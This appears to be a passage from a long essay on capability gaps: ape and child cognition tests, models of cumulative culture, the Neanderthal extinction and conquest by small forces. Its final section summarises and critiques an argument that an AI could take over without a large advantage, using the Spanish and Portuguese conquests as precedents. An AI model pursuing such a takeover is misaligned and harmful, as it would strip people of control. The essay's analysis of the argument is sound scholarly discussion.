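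These results count against ranking species on a single scale of intelligence, but they don't show that a mouse lemur is nearly as intelligent as a chimpanzee, whose brain is 230 times as large. On most of the space tasks, guessing gets about a third of the answers right. If an animal knows the answer on some trials and guesses on the rest, a score of 71% means it knew the answer more than half the time, while 51% means it knew only about a quarter of the time. The tasks may also have been too easy or too hard to separate the species. Schmitt and colleagues think the physical tasks may have been too easy for monkeys and apes, and the social tasks, which psychologists designed to study children, too hard. Mouse lemurs almost match children at judging amounts on these tests, so the tests can't be measuring most of the mental differences between them.

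### Toddlers, orphans and human testers

The choice of two-and-a-half-year-olds probably affects the comparison more than anything else. Herrmann and colleagues wanted children whom schooling had not yet influenced, which is reasonable for studying what humans start with. But the apes were much older, and later research found that children develop faster than apes. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite the view that apes can do anything children can do until the children are about three. The battery therefore tests children shortly before they surpass apes, so a tie on physical tasks is weak evidence about how apes compare with human adults.

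The apes were also unusual. The sanctuary chimpanzees and bonobos were orphans of the illegal trade in bushmeat, and people had raised them together with other young apes. Critics of research on captive animals argue that captivity is poorer than life in the wild, so captive animals may not develop all their species' abilities. Herrmann and colleagues answer that no captive apes live in richer surroundings than these, most of which spent their days in forest. Losing their mothers might still have affected how well the apes learned from others, though growing up with people may have helped them with human gestures.

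Human testers are a more serious problem for the social tasks. The children watched and communicated with a member of their own species, with a parent in the room, while the apes dealt with another species, often through a mesh panel. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no sign that it mattered whether the partner was a human or another ape. The children were also shyer than the apes in a separate temperament test.

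They also mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, because people have bred dogs to live with them. This suggests that social skills can evolve separately from other abilities, but also that the social tasks partly measure how well an animal understands people. I expect using an ape as the tester would narrow the children's lead somewhat, but probably not close a gap of 86% to 10%.

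### Neurons and information capacity

Brains show no obvious break between humans and other primates. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found that the number of neurons rises roughly in proportion to brain size in primates, but more slowly in rodents. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to what the primate pattern predicts for its size. By the same pattern, humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees. According to research that Pika and colleagues cite, songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as a primate with a brain of the same size, which may help explain how ravens can match apes in tests.

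Levy (2023), in *The prefrontal cortex*, finds a continuum from monkeys to humans in most functions of the brain's front region, but thinks its foremost part expanded dramatically in humans. He links this expansion to a larger working memory and a greater capacity for abstraction. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue instead that human brains grew across most regions, and that even the front region is mainly a scaled-up version of a chimpanzee's.

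They propose that this growth explains human abilities without any new mechanism. The increase was in information capacity, the amount of information a brain can store and pass between its parts in a given time. Their theory predicts that humans will do best even on simple tests of learning and memory, and the studies they review support this.

| Test | Humans | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Trials needed to pick the odd one out with 90% accuracy | 203 at ages 3–5, 96 at age 6 | 2,208 for chimpanzees, 3,508 for monkeys |
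| Trials needed to tell sequences apart with 90% accuracy | 30 | 400 for macaques |
| Learning pictures | More than 2,500 in five hours | 3,500–5,000 in three to five years for baboons |
| Recalling the positions of six briefly flashed numerals | 80% correct | 65% for chimpanzees, after a year of practice |
| Average length of an utterance after similar language training | Rose from 1.9 to 3.2 units of meaning for one child | Stayed at about 1.2 for one bonobo |

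These gaps are much larger than most in the Primate Cognition Test Battery. On the first test, six-year-olds learned 23 times faster than chimpanzees. Subjects in such comparisons usually differ in age, but the child and bonobo in the last row were the same age and had both been learning language since they were three months old.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also explain how a gradual increase in capacity could produce new abilities. An animal that can hold only three items in mind might see ABA but can't discover that AB repeats in ABAB. In their computer model, a learner with room for fewer than about four items found almost no patterns. No rule was shorter than the sequence it described, so the learner could do no better than memorise the sequence. With slightly more memory, it could find rules and apply them to longer sequences. The link from resources to capability would then have a threshold,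 even though brain size and neuron numbers rose smoothly.

The evidence for a threshold at four items is less convincing than the evidence for a difference in capacity. Chimpanzees remembered five numerals about as well as some people did, so they can hold enough items to notice the pattern ABAB. Cantlon and Piantadosi also say in one passage that children become able to relate four items between the ages of three and five, and in another that this happens at eleven. They cite a theorem that computers with too little memory can recognise only the simplest kinds of pattern, but the theorem is about how memory grows with the length of the input, and every brain's memory is limited.

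A general increase in capacity also doesn't obviously explain why the toddlers did so much better at copying. Cantlon and Piantadosi answer that learning by watching demands more than learning alone, because the learner has to keep up with someone else. That is plausible, but they note that researchers have rarely compared the two kinds of learning across species.

### From individual ability to power over the world

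Test scores and power have no common scale, so it means little to say that the gap in power is so many times larger than the gap in scores. It is easier to compare which species ranks higher in each. Chimpanzees beat the children at using a stick, tracking cups that change places and judging amounts after an addition, but they do not hold power over humans in any comparable area. Even the chimpanzees in these tests lived in sanctuaries that people ran.

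The tests may miss what matters, because they measure little of the large advantage in individual ability that a species has if it learns many times faster, remembers far more and can talk. Penn and colleagues would add reasoning about relations, which they think language and culture cannot fully explain.

There may also be a sharp jump between individual ability and what a species achieves. *Shared intentionality*, the ability to take part in joint goals and plans, is central to the account of Tomasello (2007), who writes that human thinking is different because people learn through others and work with them, "not more individual brainpower." Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes a similar view held by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who attributes human brilliance to information shared across generations. Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy suggest that a child who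 grew up alone on a desert island would end up with cognitive skills not very different from an ape's, a claim that Penn and colleagues quote and reject, and that nobody can ethically test by experiment.

Some archaeological evidence suggests that an ability can exist long before it has its largest effects. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* compares sequences of marks made by hunter-gatherers in Central Europe with the earliest forerunners of cuneiform writing, which appeared more than 30,000 years later. Both took roughly the same information capacity to produce. If that measure is right, people had this ability for tens of thousands of years before they had cities, states or writing. Marks on objects show only a small part of what a mind can do, but the delay is hard to explain by individual ability alone.

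The two explanations are compatible. The largest gap in the battery was in copying a solution, an individual skill that gains a child little if nobody nearby knows anything worth copying. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, say that human uniqueness "remains poorly understood".

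## Whether human culture began at a threshold

Other people usually know things worth copying, because each generation has added to what it learned from the one before. Researchers call the result *cumulative culture*, meaning accumulated knowledge that no individual could have invented alone. Several mathematical models imply that culture starts to accumulate only when people copy accurately enough or when enough of them learn from each other. In the archaeological record, however, modern behaviour appears gradually and in scattered places.

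### Why copying errors matter

Transmission fidelity is the share of a skill or piece of knowledge that survives being learned from someone else. If each generation keeps a share *τ* of what the last one knew and discovers one new unit of knowledge, the group's knowledge settles at 1/(1 − *τ*) units, just as the neutrons in a reactor with an outside source settle at a multiple of that source. A group with 50% fidelity ends up with 2 units, one with 90% has 10, and one with 99% has 100. Knowledge rises more and more steeply with fidelity, but there is no threshold short of perfect copying.

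A threshold appears if old knowledge helps people discover more. Suppose each generation also adds 5% to whatever it has learned, so it has 1.05*τ* times as much knowledge as the last generation, plus one new unit. At a fidelity of 94%, 1.05*τ* is 0.987, and knowledge levels off at about 77 units. At 96%, it is 1.008, and knowledge grows without limit. The critical fidelity in this example is 1/1.05, or about 95.2%.

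### Henrich's model and the Tasmanian case

The critical quantity can also be the number of people who learn from each other. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, used this idea to explain why the people of Tasmania lost some of their technology. Their ancestors walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit had only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these, plus hundreds of more specialised ones. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years.

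Henrich's explanation is that the isolated population was too small to keep up its most difficult skills. In the model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled member of the last one. A typical learner falls short by an amount *α*, but results vary with a spread *β*, and a lucky guess occasionally makes a learner better than the teacher. Henrich drew the learners' results from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The best of *N* draws from this curve is on average *β*(0.577 + ln *N*) above the typical result. Average skill therefore changes in each generation by

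−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

If this is positive, the best learner tends to surpass the old master and skill accumulates. If it is negative, skill decays. It is zero at the critical population size, *N* = e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577).

*Model 9*, an online tutorial by Alex Mesoudi, compares a simple skill, where *α*/*β* is 7, with a complex one, where it is 9. The critical population sizes are about 616 people for the simple skill and 4,550 for the complex one. The table shows the change in skill per generation when *β* is 1.

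| Population | Simple skill | Complex skill |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.21 | −2.21 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −1.52 |
| 5,000 | +2.09 | +0.09 |

If a population fell from 5,000 to 1,000, it would lose the complex skill but keep improving the simple one. This resembles what happened in Tasmania, where people got slightly better at making some stone tools while other technologies disappeared. Close to the critical size, the average change in skill is tiny compared with the random variation from one generation to the next, so a group just above that size could still lose skill for a long time.

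*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* discusses Bentley and O'Brien's suggestion that Henrich's result depends on two strong assumptions, the lopsided curve and the copying of the most skilled person. The first seems less important. With an ordinary bell curve, the best of a large group still beats the best of a small one, so a critical size still exists, although it rises faster as skills get harder. The second is essential, because if people copied someone at random, average skill would change by −*α* + 0.577*β* in each generation regardless of population size, and no critical size would exist. In the model in *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change*, a strong enough preference for copying popular variants can halt accumulation even in a large population.

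Some of the Tasmanian evidence is also open to dispute. Henrich counts fishing among the skills the Tasmanians probably lost, because fish bones disappear from the record about 3,800 years ago. But he acknowledges a proposal that the earlier bones came from seals' stomachs. He thinks the argument holds either way, because the Tasmanians still lacked many tools their neighbours had.

### Learning costs and a ceiling on culture

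In Henrich's model, skill rises or falls forever at the same rate. In *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Mesoudi (2011) pointed out that each generation has more to learn than the one before, which should eventually slow any rise in skill. Mathematics students in British master's programmes, for example, learn nothing that mathematicians discovered after about 1900. The age at which scientists and inventors were most likely to make a major advance rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000, and the extra years went into training.

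Mesoudi therefore made the loss from copying proportional to the skill that people are trying to copy. If *z* is the average skill, it now changes in each generation by

−*αz* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill stops rising when it reaches *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)/*α*, which is about 1.3 with Mesoudi's values of *N* = 100 people, *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 0.05.

The change also removes the critical population size, because every population can now sustain some level of skill. With the same *α* and *β*, a fall from 5,000 people to 1,000 would lower that level by 18%, from 2.27 to 1.87. A tool that requires a skill of 2 to make would still vanish completely. Tools can therefore disappear suddenly while the underlying skill declines by degrees, and this version of the model fits Tasmania about as well as Henrich's does.

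In a second, more detailed model, Mesoudi allowed new knowledge to make learning and discovery easier, as printing and better laboratory methods have done. In this model, cultural complexity grew slowly at first, then very fast, and finally levelled off.

### The valley between learning alone and copying

These models assume that everyone copies. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) asked how a species might start to rely on copying. They simulated 50 groups, each starting with ten individuals, for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years at human generation lengths. A larger brain could hold more knowledge but raised the risk of dying, while knowledge lowered that risk. Individuals inherited a tendency to learn alone or from others. Those who learned alone gained knowledge in proportion to their brain size, and those who copied gained a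 share *τ* of what the individual they copied knew, with some random variation.

The researchers called a group's culture cumulative if an individual with an average brain had less than a 0.1% chance of working out the group's average knowledge alone. When everyone started as a social learner, copying and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions as long as copying fidelity was above about 85%. When everyone started by learning alone, the threshold rose to nearly 100%.

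The threshold is so high for a species that starts with lone learners because of what biologists call a fitness valley, a stretch of poor intermediate states between two good ones. Suppose an individual can work out 10 units of knowledge alone. In a group of lone learners, the first one to copy a neighbour with 90% fidelity gets only 9 units, so natural selection works against copying. This loss is close to zero only if copying is almost perfect. In a group that has already built up 50 units, a copier gets 45 and a lone learner still gets 10, so selection favours copying. Either way of learning therefore persists once it is common.

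In the simulations that began with social learners, there was nothing to copy at first, and lone learners soon took over. But some individuals still copied, and copying spread again once the lone learners had discovered enough. So a species may cross the valley more easily if it is already inventive and has kept some habit of learning from others.

Muthukrishna and colleagues acknowledge that they "stacked the deck" against social learning, because an individual who relied on it could miss a second round of learning. This may exaggerate the thresholds. Many animals learn from each other to some extent, so the realistic starting point lies between the two extremes, though the researchers think it is closer to learning alone. It is also hard to say what a fidelity of 0.85 would mean for a real skill. The toddlers' score of 86% on copying tasks measures something different, so its closeness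 to 0.85 is a coincidence.

Besides fidelity, knowledge had to improve survival enough to outweigh the disadvantages of a large brain. If the most knowledgeable individuals had nearly all the offspring, groups tended to remain made up of large-brained individuals who learned alone. These extra conditions may help explain why cumulative culture is rare.

Accurate copying also takes time. *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* (Nakata and Takezawa, 2023) simulates learners looking for routes through a network to hidden rewards, with each round of teaching leaving them one round fewer to explore. In one test, a single round of teaching got only about 6% of students to a goal five steps away on their next try. More teaching helped when the task was too hard to master alone in the time available, but learners did better on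 easier tasks by exploring. A group with a simple culture therefore has little reason to spend time on careful teaching, which makes the valley harder to cross.

### Chains of human learners

Researchers have tried to reproduce cumulative culture in the laboratory by having people pass designs along a chain. Nakata and Takezawa describe two such experiments. Teaching had no significant effect when people made paper aeroplanes, but it helped when they built baskets to carry rice, a harder task.

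In a more recent test, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) had 570 students play a computer game about inventing tools. Simple inventions, such as a stone tool, become ingredients for more complex ones, such as an axe, and eventually for totem poles that earn points. In each chain, four people played for 25 minutes each. Every player after the first received the recipes that the previous player found, but had to make the tools again.

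Scores in the chains rose from one generation to the next, but people who played alone for four 25-minute sessions on separate days did much better in the same total time. By the fourth session, a lone player needed about 3.2 minutes to remake the old inventions, while the fourth member of a chain needed 8.7 minutes despite having fewer to remake. The lone players had practised, and they remembered failed combinations, which weren't on the list of recipes.

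Members of a chain spent 20% of their time on old inventions after one generation and 35% after three. If that share kept rising at the same rate, old inventions would take up the whole session after about twelve generations and progress would stop, as in Mesoudi's model.

Derex and colleagues doubt that an experiment could test whether culture exceeds what one person could invent in a lifetime, because the sessions are so short. The players were also adults raised in a human culture, so the chains can't show what happens below a threshold that humans crossed long ago. They do show that knowledge can accumulate gradually among people who can already copy.

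### Animals that learn what they failed to invent

One candidate for a threshold is the ability to learn from others what one couldn't invent alone. Two experiments published in March 2024 make it doubtful that only humans can do this.

In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave a puzzle box to each of two groups of chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia, 66 animals in all. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, put the ball in and push the drawer back. No chimpanzee did this in three months, although each group once broke the lid off its box and took the peanuts. The boxes stayed for another eight months with less supervision, and the researchers found no balls inside them.

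The researchers then trained one female in each group for about 20 minutes a day over eight days. During the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned to work the box. Each had watched at least nine successful attempts, and the more successes a chimpanzee had seen, the sooner it tended to learn. However, the researchers can't tell whether the learners copied the actions or learned from the others which objects mattered and worked out the rest on their own.

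*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes the other experiment, in which sugar solution was hidden in a box. A bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before it could push a red tab that uncovered the sugar. Three colonies had access to the boxes for three hours a day over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. The researchers couldn't train demonstrators without temporarily putting a reward under the blue tab. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence by foraging alongside a trained one.

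All five bees that learned to open the box had partners that squeezed past both tabs in a single movement. None of the five bees whose partners pushed the tabs separately learned to open it. The successful bees may have learned mainly by following closely behind their partners as they squeezed through. If so, a very simple kind of learning can teach an animal something it would not discover by itself.

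In both cases, though, people taught the animals a skill that the animals could not have invented themselves. Neither experiment tested whether they would improve on it or pass it on for generations. Chimpanzees also don't learn everything they are shown. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn* reports that four chimpanzees at the same sanctuary failed to learn how to make and use sharp stone tools under six social learning conditions.

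Evidence of accumulation in the wild is less direct. Van Leeuwen and colleagues cite a study that found chimpanzee communities fish for termites with different combinations of techniques. Its authors inferred that chimpanzees imitate each other and that their techniques have accumulated. Nut-cracking is more contested. For more than a year, researchers left nuts and suitable tools out for wild chimpanzees that didn't crack nuts, and none of the roughly 20 chimpanzees that visited learned to do it. The researchers concluded that nut-cracking is too hard to invent alone and may be a product of cumulative culture. Critics answered that the chimpanzees may not have wanted the nuts, and that captive chimpanzees have invented nut-cracking without a demonstration.

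People have watched Japanese macaques modify an inherited habit. In 1953 a young female called Imo began to wash the sand off sweet potatoes in a stream. Within a decade, macaques were washing them in the sea between bites, perhaps for the taste. However, a single macaque could probably have invented either version of the habit.

### Open-ended culture

Improvements can accumulate without accurate copying. Pairs of homing pigeons find more efficient routes if researchers repeatedly replace the more experienced bird with a new one. Dalmaijer (2024), in *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, reproduced this with simulated birds that knew roughly where home was, stayed close together, remembered landmarks and avoided sharp turns. The new birds didn't already know a route, so they pulled their partners slightly towards home, and each new pair remembered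 a slightly straighter path.

The improvement must end once the path is straight. Dalmaijer contrasts this with human culture, in which people also look for new problems and apply old solutions to them. On this view, human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended. A straight route home doesn't lead to further inventions, whereas control of fire made it possible to fire clay and later to smelt metal.

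The animal evidence is therefore more a reason to move the threshold than to reject it. In the example with one discovery per generation, a species that copies with 50% fidelity still ends up with twice what one generation could discover, so we should expect modest accumulation in animals even if a threshold exists. The threshold would separate species whose knowledge levels off from those whose knowledge leads to new discoveries faster than knowledge is lost.

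There may be a limit to how far human culture can grow. If Mesoudi is right, each new tool or idea makes culture as a whole harder to learn, so people have to keep raising that limit. Muthukrishna and colleagues mention that people have done this by dividing knowledge among specialists and by sending children to school.

### The archaeological record

Humans with modern anatomy may have existed for 300,000 years, but most of the evidence for art, complex tools and long-distance trade is much more recent. The anthropologist Richard Klein argued that modern behaviour began abruptly about 50,000 years ago, probably because of a genetic change that affected the brain. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued instead that its parts came together gradually in Africa.

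Finds from Africa support the gradual account. Henrich cites barbed bone points about 89,000 years old. People at Taforalt in Morocco wore shell beads some 82,000 years ago, and people in southern Africa mined and ground ochre and made ornaments at least as early. Such finds come from widely separated places and times, and become common and continuous only later. Neanderthals also used pigments, so some of these behaviours may be older than our species.

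The engraved objects from Central Europe also fit this pattern. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* examines about 260 of them, mostly from caves in southwestern Germany. Their marks carry about as much information as the earliest forerunners of cuneiform, but the same sign repeats far more often than in any modern script, so the marks were not writing in the strict sense. Their information density hardly changed in about 10,000 years, whereas that of early cuneiform signs rose measurably within about 500. Occasional older marks, including notches Neanderthals made on bones, go back at least 70,000 years and perhaps several hundred thousand.

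Henrich's model could explain why modern behaviour appeared in so many places and didn't last. Small groups would have invented things and lost them, until populations grew large enough to keep them. But Mesoudi's version, which has no critical population size, also predicts that culture becomes more complex as populations grow and simpler as they shrink. Wood, hide and other soft materials have mostly rotted away, so modern behaviour may have continued through some of the apparent gaps. The archaeological record alone can't show whether there was a threshold.

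A slow rise is nevertheless compatible with a threshold. In a hypothetical example, two groups start with no knowledge, and each generation discovers one unit and adds 5% to whatever it learns from the previous one. One group copies with 94% fidelity, just below the critical value, and the other with 96%, just above it. After 20 generations, or about 500 years, they have 18 and 22 units, a difference that an archaeologist could easily miss. After 400 generations, or 10,000 years, they have about 77 and 2,900.

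This works only if the second group stays close to the threshold. At 99% fidelity, its knowledge would eventually double about every 450 years, which would look abrupt in a record covering tens of thousands of years. If our ancestors did cross such a threshold, the record of slow, scattered change suggests that they either stayed just above it for a very long time or kept falling back below it when their groups shrank.

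## Encounters between species and between human societies

Neanderthals are a closer comparison than chimpanzees for a small capability gap. Their brains were about as large as ours, they hunted the same animals, and they lived in Europe for hundreds of thousands of years. They disappeared within a few thousand years of the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. Researchers disagree about whether any difference in ability was responsible. In human conquests and wars, too, the effect of skill is hard to separate from the effects of numbers, disease, allies and willingness to fight.

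### Overlap, interbreeding and the size of the gap

Modern humans arrived in Europe about 45,000 years ago, and Neanderthals disappeared within about 5,000 years, according to Stanford News' *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016). Kolodny and Feldman's *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (2017) gives a longer overlap of 10,000 to 15,000 years for Europe and the Levant together.

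The overlap also varied from place to place. Vidal-Cordasco, Terlato and colleagues (2023), in *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe*, divided Europe into 16 regions and dated the last Neanderthal tools and the first modern human tools in each. The two overlapped for at least 4,800 years along the lower Danube and at least 3,300 along the upper Danube. In four regions, including Britain, the Neanderthal tools stopped before the modern ones began. Some of the latest dates are disputed. Sánchez Goñi (2020), in *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution*, puts the replacement at about 36,000 years ago, but other researchers think modern carbon has contaminated the late samples from Spain and Portugal, making them look too young.

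Neanderthals and modern humans certainly met, because they had children together. *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* (Shultz, Montrey and Shultz, 2018) cites estimates that people with ancestry from outside Africa get between 1% and 4% of their DNA from Neanderthals. In 2024 Leonardo Iasi and colleagues dated most of this interbreeding to a period of about 7,000 years ending some 43,500 years ago. Evidence of fighting is much weaker, and *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* notes that nobody has substantiated claims of direct confrontation.

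The size of the capability gap is also uncertain. Many archaeologists think modern humans had better technology than Neanderthals, and perhaps better minds. Roebroeks and Soressi (2016) argue in *Neandertals revised* that the biological and cultural gaps were probably smaller than people used to think. They point out that the archaeological record changes greatly only around 40,000 years ago, tens of thousands of years after modern humans first left Africa.

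### Shared niches and a cultural advantage

Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, used the climate and terrain at archaeological sites to estimate where Neanderthals and modern humans could have lived during three periods between 43,300 and 36,500 years ago. The suitable areas overlapped broadly in the first two periods. The third was warmer and wetter, which should have given Neanderthals more territory, but their sites from that period appear only near the Mediterranean. Modern humans, meanwhile, spread across most of central and southern Europe. Banks and colleagues concluded that competition drove the Neanderthals out.

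The final step of this argument depends on five Neanderthal sites. Three tests examined whether the Neanderthals' earlier niche predicted those sites, and none reached the usual 5% significance level. If the late Iberian dates are wrong, some of the sites may also belong to an earlier period. The finding that the two populations needed similar things has more support. Fabre, Condemi and colleagues (2011), in *Neanderthals versus Modern Humans*, compared carbon and nitrogen in bones and found signs of similar diets.

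Competition for the same food doesn't determine which population wins. *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) adds culture to the equations ecologists use for competing populations. In this model, a larger population produces more innovations, and better skills let the land support more people. *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018) describes a simpler version, in which a region can support many more people once enough of its inhabitants have a useful skill, such as making small stone blades.

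Suppose a region can support 500 Neanderthals or 500 modern humans, or 1,000 of either species once at least 60 of its members there have a particular skill. In the long run, a tenth of any population has the skill. Each individual uses 60% as much of the other species' resources as a member of that species does. The species are otherwise identical. A group of 150 modern humans, 80 of them skilled, enters a region with 500 Neanderthals, 50 of them skilled.

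If the newcomers multiply faster than they forget, they keep at least 60 skilled people and grow towards 1,000, and the Neanderthals die out. If they forget faster than they multiply, the number of skilled newcomers soon drops below 60. The region can then support only 500 newcomers, the same limit as for Neanderthals, and the two species settle at about 310 each. This is a threshold effect, and the smaller group can win without any difference in innate ability. Popular Archaeology's *Study suggests how modern humans drove Neanderthals to extinction* reports that, in the original model, the minimum number of newcomers needed to displace the Neanderthals fell as the newcomers' cultural advantage grew.

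The jump from 500 to 1,000 is an assumption, although Wakano and colleagues say that other functions wouldn't change the qualitative behaviour. Their version also assumes that Neanderthals couldn't learn the skill from the newcomers. It therefore shows that a cultural threshold could have decided the outcome, but no one has independently measured how many skilled people a region needed.

A small advantage can be decisive without a threshold. Shultz and colleagues simulated a line of 50 Neanderthal bands and 50 modern bands. When a band at the border died out, its neighbours competed for the empty place. Each win or loss moved the border by one place, so this is the gambler's ruin problem with 50 units on each side. If modern bands won 51% of these contests, they would take over the whole line 88% of the time, and if they won 52%, 98% of the time. With 200 bands on each side, winning 51% of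 contests would be enough to take over 99.97% of the time. The chance of takeover rises steeply but smoothly with the advantage, and the advantage in any one contest might be far too small for archaeologists to see.

The results from the 16 regions complicate the case for competition. Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues found that Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped for longer where the land could support more small and medium-sized prey. The lower Danube could support about six times as much small prey per square kilometre as the southern Balkans. In the southern Balkans, the best estimates leave a gap of more than 5,000 years between the last Neanderthal tools and the first tools made by modern humans. In the basic competition equations, doubling the food supply for both populations doubles their sizes without changing which one survives. Food would matter more if scarcity made small groups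 likely to die out by chance, or if plentiful small game let the two species hunt different prey. If Neanderthals had left the southern Balkans 5,000 years before modern humans arrived, competition can't explain their disappearance there.

### Extinction without a difference in ability

Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, asked whether Neanderthals could have died out simply because there were so few of them. They gave simulated Neanderthals the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers and left modern humans out. Inbreeding alone rarely caused extinction except in groups of about 50. Allee effects, the difficulties that animals have in finding mates or helpers when their numbers are low, were much more dangerous. In the model, the share of women who give birth each year is

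0.33 × *N*/(*N* + *A*)

where *N* is the population and *A* is the strength of the effect. A population that started with 1,000 people died out in all ten simulations, each lasting up to 10,000 years, when *A* was about 300. This lengthens the average interval between births from three years to four, which is well within the range for living hunter-gatherers.

This model can also produce a threshold, but in population size rather than ability. A population that falls below a certain size has fewer births than deaths and shrinks further.

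This explanation does not account well for the timing. Neanderthals had been the only humans in Europe for about 350,000 years. If bad luck could have ended them at any time, the chance that it would happen in the 5,000 years after modern humans arrived is only about one in 70. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that modern humans hastened the process by settling between Neanderthal groups and cutting them off from each other. This explains the timing without assuming that modern humans were more capable, but it makes them part of the cause.

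DNA studies published in 2026 give a mixed picture of the last Neanderthals. *What Killed the Neanderthals?* (Kuta, 2026) reports that most of those who lived between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago came from one lineage and had very similar DNA. But *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) describes a study that found almost no sign of mating between close relatives among 27 individuals who lived in Belgium and France shortly before the extinction. A species can have little genetic variety overall while people in one area still find partners outside the family. The second study makes it less likely that inbreeding was destroying every group before modern humans arrived.

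Kolodny and Feldman propose that chance and migration were enough for modern humans to replace Neanderthals. In their model, a band in Europe occasionally dies out, and a copy of another band, chosen at random, takes its place. Neither species has an advantage, but modern human bands keep arriving from Africa. If modern humans die out in Europe, later arrivals can re-establish them, but no migration can bring back the Neanderthals. As long as migration goes only in this direction, Neanderthals always die out eventually.

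Shultz and colleagues object that one-way migration may itself be a hidden advantage, since equal fitness wouldn't explain it. They also argue that chance is too slow. In their model of 100 bands arranged in a line, replacement by chance would take at least 50,000 years if each band lasted 20 years. Chance works faster in Kolodny and Feldman's main model, where the bands aren't in a line. With 5,000 people in bands of 50, it can account for an overlap of 12,000 years if territories changed hands at least about once every 500 years. An overlap of 5,000 years would require a change about once every 200 years, which is still plausible.

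A stronger objection is that modern humans replaced not only the Neanderthals but also the Denisovans in Asia and archaic humans in Africa. If each replacement were a coin toss, modern humans would win all three only one time in eight. But a larger home population, which is an advantage in resources rather than capability, would have helped them every time.

Recent simulations give more weight to the role of modern humans. Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction* describes a climate-based model in which only competition explained how quickly the Neanderthals disappeared. Anthropology.net's *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) reports that in another model, climate rarely drove the Neanderthals extinct unless modern human populations grew large. ABC Color's *Un estudio vincula la expansión del Homo sapiens con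 la desaparición neandertal* (2026) covers a University of Cantabria study that attributes the extinction partly to the expansion of modern humans, and finds that connections between Neanderthal groups helped them survive environmental changes.

Specialists mostly favour population size over intelligence as the explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance. In *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021) asked 216 respondents, most of them researchers in the field, to rate possible causes from 0 to 6. Population size came first, averaging 4.4. Modern humans' cognitive advantages scored 2.2, the second-lowest rating, while their social advantages scored 3.2. This leaves open why Neanderthals were so few. If modern humans' skills let more of them live on the same land, capability accounts for part of the effect of population size.

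### Conquest by small forces

Societies can differ greatly in capability even if their members have the same natural abilities. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used three conquests to argue that a small group can sometimes take over a large region with only a modest advantage in technology and cunning.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men, although an army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. Afonso de Albuquerque took the ports of Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515, with at most a few thousand men at a time, and gave Portugal control of much of the Indian Ocean's trade. Kokotajlo stressed that the invaders knew little about the places they attacked and often fought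 among themselves. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him. Kokotajlo argued that if such groups could succeed, an AI might not need an enormous lead either.

Readers, including the researcher Matthew Barnett, replied that Kokotajlo had given too little weight to disease. In 1520, after the people of the Aztec capital had driven out the Spaniards and inflicted heavy losses on them, smallpox reached the city and killed the new emperor and much of the population. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor and helped start the civil war that Atahualpa had only just won when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo accepted part of this criticism and added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption.

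Afonso's conquests are the best answer to the point about disease, because people around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same diseases as Europeans. But he took ports and sea routes and left the large inland states alone. The conquerors therefore took the least land and ruled the fewest people in the one case where disease did not help them.

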